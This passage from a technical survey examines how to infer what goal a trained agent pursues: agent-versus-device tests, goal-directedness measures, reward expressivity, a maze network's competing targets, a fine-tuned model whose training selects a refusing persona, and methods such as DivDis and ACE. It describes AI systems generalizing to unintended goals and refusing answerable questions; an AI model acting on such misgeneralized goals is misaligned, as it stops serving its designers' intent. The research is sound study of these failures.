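P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. An agent pursues one of the balloons, taking a best action with probability 1 − e and another action with probability e. The observer does not know e and averages over all values from 0 to 1, so a lack of skill is not by itself evidence against having a goal.

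To see how this works, suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two actions, and exactly one of the two is best each time. If k of its choices are best for some goal, averaging over e gives the sequence a probability of

1 / (21 × C(20, k)),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to place k successes among 20 choices. With 19 best choices this is 1 in 420, whereas tossing a coin for each choice would produce the sequence with a probability of about 1 in a million. The goal remains a good explanation despite the mistake. With 10 best choices it is 1 in 3.9 million, which is worse than coin tossing.

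The same thing happened on the grid. One route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet the calculation favoured an agent over a device by about 100,000 to 1. It classified running in circles and following walls as device behaviour, and gave random movement a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device.

However, averaging over every value of e makes one of the strange pairs plausible again. The formula gives 1 in 21 when none of the 20 choices are best, the same as when all of them are. In the corridor, the goal of reaching the right end, with an error rate near 1, therefore explains an agent that always goes left just as well as the goal of reaching the left end does. The problem is smaller on a grid with four directions, because an agent that only avoided the best move would spread its choices over the other three. Limiting e to values below one half would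 remove the problem in the corridor, but the observer cannot get that kind of assumption from the data.

Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had built to imitate different kinds of generalization. The two middle columns give the negative logarithm of the probability each explanation assigns to the paths, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

| Constructed path | Agent | Device | Probability of agent |
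|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the wrong goal in the second row from the lost skill in the third. But these are extreme cases, with paths that are either perfect or almost aimless, and none came from a trained agent. The two runners are harder to tell apart because both goals explain their behavior equally well in levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Only levels with the coin elsewhere would reveal B's goal, so we would still need to find a situation in which the two goals lead to different behavior.

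Whether a system is judged to be an agent or a device also depends on which devices the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues note that if the class of devices includes every program, it contains one that interprets descriptions of agents, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by only a fixed amount. They call the resulting probability subjective. Langosco and colleagues add that choosing a useful prior over goals is hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

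### Measures of goal-directedness

Later work measures how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as either an agent or a device. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, defines such a measure for a known utility function, which acts as a reward function here. The measure uses the most random policy that achieves each possible score. Its value is how well the most accurate of these policies predicts the agent's choices. A high value means the agent's performance is unlikely to be an accident.

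Suppose each level offers one choice, between the coin on the left and the empty right-hand end. If an agent chooses the coin 97 per cent of the time, the best predictor is the policy that chooses it at random with the same frequency. This policy improves on guessing with equal odds by 0.81 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit for an agent that always chooses the coin. The measure is lower whether the agent made occasional mistakes or only weakly preferred the coin. An agent that never chooses the coin also gets the full 1 bit, because zero is an achievable score and only one policy achieves it. The score is therefore also needed to tell whether the agent is seeking the coin or avoiding it.

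*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, explicitly accounts for capability when measuring goal-directedness. It defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the capabilities it has, whereas performance on a task mostly reflects the capabilities themselves. The paper tests language models on tasks that require several capabilities at once and finds that most models are not fully goal-directed.

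We can apply this idea to the two runners. If we tested jumping separately, we would expect A to score 0.97 when it tried its best to reach the coin, and it does score 0.97 wherever the coin is. We would expect B to score 1, but it scores 0 when the coin is never in its usual place. By this measure, A uses all of its ability to pursue the coin and B uses none. But it is hard to test ability separately. Researchers can ask a language model to perform each part of a task, though it still might not try. Runner B takes no instructions and never approaches a misplaced coin, so its record shows that it can jump but not that it could recognize or reach a coin in an unusual place.

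The 2025 critique *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* identifies conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. The calculations above support the weaker conclusion that the measures give definite answers once someone has specified the candidate goals and the kinds of mistake to allow for, but that different specifications can lead to different answers.

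### Goals and beliefs

So far we have assumed that a planner knows where the coin is and where its moves lead. If it can be mistaken about these things, another explanation of Runner B is that it wants the coin and believes the coin is always at the right-hand end.

Goals and beliefs can substitute for each other by degrees. Let the coin be worth 1 to an agent and the right end worth v, and let q be the probability the agent assigns to the coin being at the right end. Otherwise it expects the coin on the left. Going right is worth q + v and going left is worth 1 − q, so the agent goes right if

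v > 1 − 2q.

When q = 0.9, the agent goes right even if it places no value on the right end, but when q = 0.2, it goes right only if v is above 0.6. If we see the agent go right, we can conclude only that the inequality holds, because a strong belief can make it go right even when it doesn't value the right end.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" only for the kind of ambiguity found in CoinRun, where the environment stays fixed and the goal varies. But the paper also separates the true environment from the agent's model of it, which allows a false belief to stand in for a different goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the broader problem that beliefs, desires and actions form a triad, and knowing only the actions leaves the other two very underdetermined.

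If we know either an agent's goals or its beliefs about the world, we can use its behaviour to infer the other. Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals by assuming that the agent knows its environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates how to infer beliefs when the agent's utility is known, using an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose the agent cares only about curing the patient, and we offer it treatment A, whose success rate is known, or treatment B, whose success rate we want it to estimate. If it switches from B to A when A's rate reaches 70 per cent, it must believe that B works 70 per cent of the time. But if it also dislikes giving B, as much as it would dislike a 10-point drop in the chance of a cure, the same switch implies that it believes B works 80 per cent of the time.

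*Math for AI safety* then discusses Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned how the environment works. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that their result takes the agent's utility as given. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what an agent guided by a world model might do in a new environment, and present them as a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone.

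The usual way to tell a false belief from a different goal is to give the agent new evidence. A person who wanted the coin would stop and turn back on seeing it on a ledge. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents can't learn from new evidence during a run, because their networks have no memory and respond only to the current picture. If an agent runs past a visible coin, it may have failed to recognize the coin or may not have wanted it, and the run is equally compatible with both explanations. Further training on levels with misplaced coins would probably correct either fault, so its success wouldn't show which one the agent had.

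Language models can report what they believe. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 200 runs by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through grid worlds in which the best action is always known, to find out whether mistakes come from false beliefs about the state, unsuitable preferences, or a failure to turn beliefs and preferences into action. Preferences inferred from the model's moves predicted 29.2 per cent of new moves before the model had reasoned and 45.2 per cent afterwards. In three examples where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked and chose that direction anyway. If those reports were accurate, neither a false belief nor a wish to hit walls explains the moves well, which leaves a failure to turn beliefs and preferences into action. However, three examples are only an illustration, and a model's report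 may not reflect what produced its move.

### What failed in the longer taxi task

Gross and colleagues' taxi policies are a good test of these distinctions. They behaved identically over five jobs, but over seven jobs some were certain to succeed and others were certain to fail.

It is easy to invent a different goal to explain the failures. For example, a taxi might have the goal of completing five jobs and no more, which fits the original task perfectly. But after the fifth job, every action serves that goal equally well, so it can't be used to predict what the taxi does next. Like the zero reward, it leaves all the real information in the planner. A goal such as returning to a particular corner after the fifth job would give a testable prediction. Supporting it would require evidence that the taxi heads for that corner efficiently from different places, which the published success rates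 don't provide.

Lack of skill is the more natural explanation. The networks learned only by copying, without receiving any reward, and after the fifth job their input included a job count that had not appeared in training, for which a network's output can be almost arbitrary. One policy completed six jobs with a probability of exactly one half, which could mean that it could handle passengers at only two of the four possible places. That looks more like a gap in its learning than a preference for some passengers, though the rate alone cannot rule out a preference.

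To narrow this down, the researchers could hold the job-count input at a familiar value, such as 4, after the fifth job and change nothing else. If the taxi then worked normally, that would show it can still drive and collect passengers and that the unfamiliar count caused the failure. The researchers could then restore the true count and apply the agent-or-device test to the taxi's path. Aimless or repetitive movement would indicate a capability failure, and an efficient route to some other place would be evidence of a different goal.

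The researchers would also need to know how well an optimal policy does on each longer task. None of the five taxis had any chance of completing nine jobs, but if the fuel cannot last that long, those failures reflect neither the taxis' goals nor their skill.

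## Whether a trained agent has a single goal

The explanations of the taxis and the two runners assumed that each agent had one goal, and left open only what that goal was and how well the agent pursued it. Krakovna and Kramar make this assumption explicit when they suppose that an agent learns a goal in training and that a reward function can represent it. But some goals cannot be expressed as a reward function, and a network may act on different goals in different situations.

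### Goals that no reward function expresses

A Markov reward function gives a reward for each step that cannot depend on anything that happened before that step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* which tasks such a function can express. In one of their counterexamples, described roughly here, an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does and presses a red or a green button in each. Its task is to press different colours in the two rooms. Two of the four possible policies do this: red then green (RG) and green then red (GR).

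A policy's return depends on a reward for its button in the first room plus a discounted reward for its button in the second. For any reward function, therefore,

V(RG) + V(GR) = V(RR) + V(GG),

because each side contains the same four button rewards. If RG and GR were both better than the other two policies, the left side would be larger. So a reward function that makes RG and GR optimal must make RR and GG optimal too.

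An agent that follows RG can still have a reward function. A reward of 1 for red in the first room and 1 for green in the second makes RG the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that such a function exists for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. But the goal that RG and GR share, pressing two different colours, has no reward function. A Rashomon set of reward functions would therefore list a separate goal for each of these two agents and leave out the shared one. The omission would matter if the red button in the first room broke. An agent that wanted different colours would switch to red in the second room, while an agent with the reward function above would still press green there.

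Allowing a tolerance helps with some tasks. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement: the acceptable policies must all be within ε of the best, and every other policy must fall outside that margin. In other words, the acceptable policies must form a Rashomon set. Suppose the task is to press red in at least one room. No reward function makes exactly RR, RG and GR optimal, because GG would then be optimal as well. But with a reward of 1 for red and 0 for green, and a discount factor of 0.9, RR returns 10, RG 5.3, GR 4.7 and GG 0, so a tolerance of 6 includes the three acceptable policies and excludes GG. No tolerance works for the task of pressing different colours, because no reward function gives both RG and GR higher returns than both RR and GG.

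Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function, and this became more common as the policies in a set differed more. However, random sets are not a fair sample of the goals people give agents. Some failures also seem harmless. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a counterexample in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, so no reward function can rank one above the other.

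Skalse and Abate examine more ordinary goals. An agent might want to maximize the smaller of two totals, such as apples and shields. What it should collect next then depends on what it already has, which the state may not record. They prove that one reward function can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if that ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. An agent might also be cautious and prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, any other reward function that ranks all conceivable runs in the same order only rescales the returns and adds a constant, so the gamble would still have the higher average return.

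Skalse and Abate's third kind of goal concerns what an agent could do, for example "always be able to return to the start". Suppose the training corridor has a one-way door from cell 4 into cell 5. An agent that preserves its ability to return will then behave the same as one that just avoids cell 5. If a test moves the door so that it leads from cell 2 into cell 1, the first agent will avoid cell 1 and the second will still avoid cell 5. Avoiding cell 5 is easy to write as a reward function. For the goal of being able to return, Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment some reward function ranks policies the same way the goal does. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, no single reward function does this in every environment. So unless the state records where the door is, every reward function that fits the training is at best a proxy for this goal, and a Rashomon set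 of reward functions cannot contain the intended goal at any tolerance.

One remedy is to give an agent several reward functions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of reward functions can characterize it. In the two rooms, one reward could count red presses and another green ones, and the agent would need a return of at least 4 on each. RG and GR meet both requirements, while RR and GG each earn nothing on one of the rewards.

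### A maze network with two targets

The maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese may have more than one goal in a different sense. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the same network went to the cheese in some mazes, towards the top-right corner in others, and to neither in a few.

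They looked for a pattern in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square, which they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time in mazes it had not been fitted to. It used three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight line and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

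Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. A single reward function could explain part of this. An agent that values both the cheese and the corner, and discounts the future, will go to the cheese when it is close and to the corner when the cheese is far away. But only the number of steps should matter to such an agent, so it should treat cheese 12 steps away the same whether it lies just behind a wall or at the far end of a long passage. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance predicted the network's choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. This counts against an agent that plans well for a single reward function, but not against one that has a single reward function and overlooks distant cheese when planning.

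They then examined the activity about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. By inspecting these, they found 11 channels in which the high values followed the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

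When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one channel of the network to +5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit did not work for every location, and it worked less well farther from the route to the top-right corner. On 13-by-13 mazes, their measure of how readily the agent took the path to a chosen square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network probably also tracks cheese in ways they did not find.

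In another set of experiments, they added or subtracted whole patterns of activity and measured the effects at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese. The "top-right vector" comes from comparing its activations in a maze with those in a version whose reachable top-right point is higher.

| Intervention | Effect at the decision square |
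|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No change in heading for the cheese |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to head for the corner |

Subtracting the first vector while adding the second produced both effects, which suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly separate. But if each vector simply turned a desire up or down, one would expect all four interventions to work.

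The channels may also represent where the cheese is rather than how much the agent wants it. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving cheese at that spot. Editing an activation could likewise make the network perceive cheese that isn't there. The interventions are good evidence that the network uses information about the cheese's position and that researchers can manipulate this information. The evidence that it has two goals comes mostly from its behaviour in unaltered mazes.

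The training plausibly explains that behaviour. The cheese could be anywhere in a region of 25 squares, so an agent that went only to the exact corner would have missed it in many mazes. An agent that headed for the top right and turned towards the cheese when nearby would have found it nearly every time. This rule fits the training about as well as always seeking the cheese, so both rules belong to the same Rashomon set at a small tolerance.

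### Shard theory

Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze study, had proposed a general account of such behaviour with Quintin Pope a year earlier. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes it. Pope and Turner describe human values as shards, which are influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. Reward forms shards by strengthening whatever thoughts led to it. If someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, the thoughts that led to the meeting become more likely in similar circumstances, and over time the person develops a tendency to seek out friends.

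*Shard theory is it true for humans* retells another of Pope and Turner's examples, about a baby that likes juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around to find one, and then to think about where one might be. Each step helps it get juice, but reward does not install "maximize juice" as a single rule. The same could be true of AI systems, since developers often train them by reinforcement too. A 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP describes the alternatives as "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

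The maze network fits the second description fairly well. In training, the agent received reward when it was near both the top right and the cheese, and either feature can now attract it. Mini and colleagues also found mostly similar patterns in over a dozen networks trained with cheese regions of other sizes. But these networks share one design and all run in one kind of maze. Shard theory is also hard to test because nobody can state exactly what counts as a shard, so almost any inconsistent behaviour could be attributed to several shards. *Exploring shard like behavior* studies the same maze network to work towards a definition based on the network's internal parts.

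### Training that selects among policies

In the maze network, the situation seems to determine which target the agent pursues. A language model can also have several ways of behaving, with chance partly determining which one it uses. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built such a model to find out how further training would affect it.

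They took a set of multiple-choice questions and presented each one under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". They invented two characters: Alice, who answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob, who does the reverse. From 375 questions they wrote 1,500 sample answers, one for each combination of question, label and character, and began each answer with the character's name. They then fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, on all of them. Under either label, the fine-tuned model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

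Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model only on questions with label A. They rewarded correct answers regardless of the name. They tested each model under both labels, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement on A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under label A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy under label B | 0.40 | 0 |
| Chance of replying as Alice | About 0.5 | Nearly 1 |

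Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. The model could still answer, since the questions were identical and its accuracy under label A was close to the original Gemma model's 0.65. Training had made it reply as Alice, who refuses under label B.

Accuracy under label A did not double when Alice's share doubled. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to having the model always choose its most likely next word, which turns a slight preference for one name into a certainty. When they let the model choose words at random according to its probabilities, accuracy doubled, from 0.30 to 0.60, in a preliminary test.

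A refusal takes no skill, so this result is a doubtful case of goal misgeneralization. A variant of the experiment comes closer. Instead of refusing, the characters gave the letter after the correct one, such as C when B was right, which a model can do reliably only if it knows the correct answer. Training under one label again made the model worse under the other. The same happened with three other models, with two different sets of questions in place of the labels, and with characters who reasoned in English or Chinese instead of giving a name.

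### How the weights shift

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse a simplified version of this process. Suppose a model follows policy i with probability wᵢ, the policies themselves never change, and policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ in training. The model's average reward is then

R̄ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each weight comes from an adjustable score ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e raised to the power ηᵢ. If training changes the scores in the direction that increases R̄ fastest, each score changes at the rate

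wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

A policy gains weight if it earns more than the average reward and loses weight if it earns less. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward eventually goes to zero. They also show that if two policies both earn the highest reward but one starts with more weight, the ratio between their weights keeps growing. The factor wᵢ in the formula causes this, because the model follows the policy with more weight more often and so reinforces it more.

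In CoinRun, this could mean that training favours one of two goals that it rewards equally. Suppose a model starts with a 50 per cent chance of running to the right-hand end, a 30 per cent chance of seeking the coin and a 20 per cent chance of wandering. In training, the first two earn a reward of 1 and wandering earns 0. The formula then gives the following weights.

| Stage of training | Right-hand end | Coin | Wandering |
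|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Wandering has fallen to 1% | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| Wandering has fallen to 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

The coin policy loses most of its weight even though it earns as much reward as the other policy throughout. Both policies belong to the Rashomon set at zero tolerance, so membership alone does not predict this result. It can be predicted from the starting weights, which here make it very different from a random draw among the goals that fit.

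It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary training. Barzdukas and colleagues put the two policies into the model themselves, gave the policies names, and labeled the tasks obviously. They regard the model as showing that such failures are possible, and do not expect natural failures to resemble it closely. Real training also changes the policies, not just the choice between them. But the experiment does show that training performance can rise entirely through choosing among abilities and habits the model already had.

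Before the second stage of training, a single reward function describes this model poorly. Under any reward function, a mixture's reward is the weighted average of its policies' rewards, so the mixture can be optimal only if Alice and Bob are both optimal. The function would therefore have to value a correct answer and a refusal equally under each label. Such a function would fit the mixture, but it would not predict that a little training on label A would end all refusals under that label.

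### Rewards that depend on the past

One reply to the two-room example is to let rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. Any deterministic policy, even one that depends on the past, is then optimal for some reward function. One such function gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes given the history so far, and 0 otherwise.

A reward function of this kind only restates the behaviour, because to write it down for a new situation, one must already know what the agent will do there. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs in which the reward lists the agent's moves. Abel and colleagues leave histories out partly because there are too many to learn about one by one. With two possible moves at each step, there are about a thousand sequences of 10 moves and about a million of 20.

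A little memory can be useful, though. If the state in the two-room task includes the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour makes both RG and GR optimal and excludes RR and GG. This function is short, and it predicts what the agent will do if the red button in the first room breaks. Unlike the list of moves, it covers many situations with one rule. Some goals need memory, which is a reason to widen the class of candidates, but if the class includes every function of the past, each agent fits some member perfectly, so the fit is uninformative.

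### Probable and predictive

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* takes two tests for definitions of an agent's objective from Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind *Goal Misgeneralization*. An objective should be probable, meaning that trained agents are likely to have one, and predictive, meaning that knowing it lets us work out what an agent will do in new situations. Shah doubted that any available definition passes both tests. Definitions that pass one tend to fail the other, as the next table shows.

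| What "objective" means | Probable? | Predictive? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward that the designers used in training | Yes | No, as CoinRun shows |
| Any reward function under which the training behaviour is optimal | Yes | No, since these functions disagree elsewhere |
| Any function that describes the agent's behaviour everywhere | Yes | No, since one must know the behaviour first |
| A simple function that does so | Not clearly | Yes |
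| A standard inside the network, by which it searches for good outcomes | Not clearly | Yes |

The second row is the training-compatible goal set. Krakovna and Kramar's predictions from this set are only as probable as their assumption that the agent has learned a goal. The maze network and the Alice and Bob model are both reasons to doubt that assumption, but neither refutes it, because larger agents trained on more varied tasks might develop simpler objectives.

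A rule that names a few goals and the conditions for each might do reasonably well on both tests. For the maze network, such a rule was right in 82.4 per cent of new mazes, which is better than either goal alone would have done. The rule would be less useful in a situation with a feature that none of the studied mazes had, because it doesn't cover how that feature would affect the choice.

### Coherent preferences in language models

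*Utility Engineering* (2025) presents evidence that large language models have something like a single objective. It tests whether one utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, could account for a model's choices across many scenarios. The stated preferences of more capable models tended to be more coherent in this sense.

A model's preferences are incoherent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores for the three options can reproduce those choices. A model that chose at random in each pair would form such a loop in a quarter of all groups of three, so a large model with few loops is not just choosing at random. Its low number of loops also counts against the idea that language models only repeat opinions from their training text, with no order among them.

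But a mixture of goals can look coherent too. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C in 60 per cent of its answers and reverses the order in the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 60 per cent of the time. These averages contain no cycle, so a single set of utilities can rank the outcomes. The exact percentages could still reveal the mixture. Under the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, a single-goal agent that picks A over B and B over C 60 per cent of the time should pick A over C about 69 per cent of the time, not 60.

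A model's stated preferences may also have little to do with what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* found that, in grid worlds, preferences inferred from a model's moves predicted fewer than half of its new moves. The small model that Mishra and colleagues trained to favour option A chose between honest work and killing largely by the position of the options, which no utility function over the two outcomes can reproduce. A small model trained this way is weak evidence about the largest models. But the result means that a test of coherence should vary the wording and order of the options, since a preference that changes with them is not a preference between outcomes.

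The evidence on language models is therefore mixed, and the studies on each side partly measure different things. A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked about them directly and still act on simpler habits during a task. Its behavior during the task matters more for goal misgeneralization.

### What is left of a set of goals

The Rashomon set of policies also contains mixtures of its members. If two policies are in the set, so is any agent that picks one of them at random at the start of each run, because its average shortfall cannot exceed the larger of the two policies' shortfalls.

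Describing an agent by a single goal can leave out a lot, as three agents in the corridor show. The first has one reward function, with a weight of 0.6 on the coin and 0.4 on the right end. The second is a mixture that seeks the coin in 60 per cent of runs and the right end in the others. The third goes to the coin if the coin is at most one cell away and otherwise goes to the right end. In training, with the coin in cell 5, all three go right from cell 3 and earn the full reward of 9. The table gives each agent's average coin reward when the coin is in cell 1.

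| Agent | Starting in cell 3 | Starting in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted reward function | 9 | 10 |
| Random mixture | 5.4 | 6 |
| Rule that depends on distance | 0 | 10 |

An observer who tested the agents only from cell 2 might conclude that the third one seeks the coin. The test would be fair, since the coin and the right end lie in opposite directions, but its result would not carry over to cell 3. With the mixture, even repeating the same test could give a different result. One well-chosen distinguishing situation could settle what agents would do in many others if they had single goals, but if they may switch goals, it settles this only for situations that the agent treats as similar.

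The number of candidates also grows quickly if an agent's goal can vary between situations. Suppose two goals fit the training and there are ten kinds of new situation. There are two possibilities if the agent must have the same goal in all of them, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if it can have either goal in each kind. Most of these would be irregular mixtures of the two goals, and training probably favours the more regular ones, but the training score does not rule out any of them.

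A set of goals is still useful if it can include conditional rules and if each entry comes with the range of situations where it has been tested. "Seek the cheese" and "go to the corner" could both stay in the set as descriptions of the maze network's behaviour in training. For its behaviour in new mazes, "go to the cheese if it is near, and otherwise towards the corner" is a better entry than either.

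## Whether tools built for Rashomon sets work on goals

A set of near-best models is useful for prediction because people can search it for models that disagree, let the models vote, refer disputed cases to a person, or pick the simplest model. If the goals that fit an agent's training form a similar set, these tools should work on goals too.

### Searching for models that disagree

Training a network many times with different seeds can miss disagreement, because every run may settle on the same easy solution. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, showed this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a garment and a vehicle. In training, any one picture was enough to determine the label. In each of four tests, only one picture still matched the label and the other three were random. Models from standard training relied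 on the handwritten digit and little else. They scored 99.8 per cent when the handwritten digit matched the label and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, when the house number or the vehicle did.

Teney and colleagues then trained several models together and penalized any two that responded to the same changes in the input. The gradient ∇f(x) gives the direction in which a small change to picture x would alter model f's output most. For each pair of models the penalty is

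cos²(angle between ∇f₁(x) and ∇f₂(x)),

which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. With this penalty alone, the models satisfied the condition by relying on isolated pixels. A second penalty therefore discouraged them from responding to changes that do not occur in natural pictures. With both penalties and some further training, a group of eight models included one that scored 90.9 per cent on house numbers, another that scored 81.4 per cent on garments and another that scored 67.4 per cent on vehicles. Models trained directly on the test conditions did about as well.

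These are the scores of the best model for each test, so achieving them requires knowing which model to pick. Accuracy on ordinary data does not help with this choice, but a few labels from the new conditions may. On a set of tumour images, labels for 1 per cent of the images from new hospitals were enough to predict almost perfectly each model's accuracy on all the images from those hospitals.

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), builds this choice into its procedure. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads, which all learn to fit the labelled data. A second term in the loss makes their answers statistically independent on unlabelled cases from the new conditions. Independence works better than opposition, because a classifier that always contradicts another relies on the same features. A person then labels a few of the cases on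 which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the head with the most correct answers. If all the cows in training stood on grass and all the camels on sand, one head might learn the animal and another the background. Labelling one picture of a cow in the desert would then show which head had learned the animal.

Lee and colleagues present their near-optimal sets as an extension of Rashomon sets. They tested DivDis on pictures of water birds and land birds that always had a matching background in training. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the chosen head was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to choose between the ensemble's two networks raised its score only to 36 per cent, because neither had learned to ignore the background.

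The search also depends on the share of new data on which the candidate rules disagree, which *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong et al., 2025) calls the mix rate. It found that DivDis worked best at a mix rate of 0.5, while D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that makes models disagree as much as possible, worked best at 1. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) also found that such methods were very sensitive to the unlabelled data, and that training more models did not solve the problem.

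ACE, Daniels and colleagues' method, needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled cases and a bound of 0.1, it would by default pick the 50 cases where the first head is most likely to answer yes and the second no, and the 50 where the reverse is most likely. Training then makes the heads disagree more confidently on only those 100 cases. The method does badly if the bound is higher than the true mix rate. The heads can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

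### Two reward functions for CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary version of ACE to search for reward functions. They knew of no earlier use of such methods in reinforcement learning. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. This produces pictures of situations that earned a reward and situations that did not.
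2. The agent explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right. It stores pictures from the first 50 steps of each and receives no reward.
3. ACE compares the two collections and produces two candidate reward functions that fit the rewards seen in training. In the experiment, one function rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded reaching the coin.
4. A person looks at one high-scoring picture for each function and picks the one that shows success.
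5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, with the chosen function as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the resulting agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They also trained a "prudent" agent to maximize the average of the two functions, which required no human choice.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moves to the right | 55.5% |
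| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Prudent agent | 65.4% |
| Agent with the chosen reward function | 71.7% |

The agent with the chosen function also turned back for coins it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many exploratory levels.

None of the agents in the table received a true reward in the new levels, but the successful one benefited from unlabelled levels. These made it possible to form new hypotheses and then to understand them, much as *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* describes for classifiers. Unlike the standard agent, the successful agent also practised there, so some of its advantage may come from practice. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent another 100,000 steps in the new levels with the right-end function as its reward. The best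 agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, and the coin rate alone doesn't show whether the cause was a faulty reward function or too little skill.

The search carried over easily from vision because a reward function of this kind is a classifier that sorts pictures into rewarded and unrewarded. It therefore has its own loss, and no planner is needed until the agent trains on it. But the two functions are hypotheses about what the designers wanted, and the search does not examine what the first agent had learned to pursue. The procedure replaces the learned goal without identifying it, so if that agent had some third goal, such as reaching the tall wall, the procedure could succeed without anyone discovering that goal.

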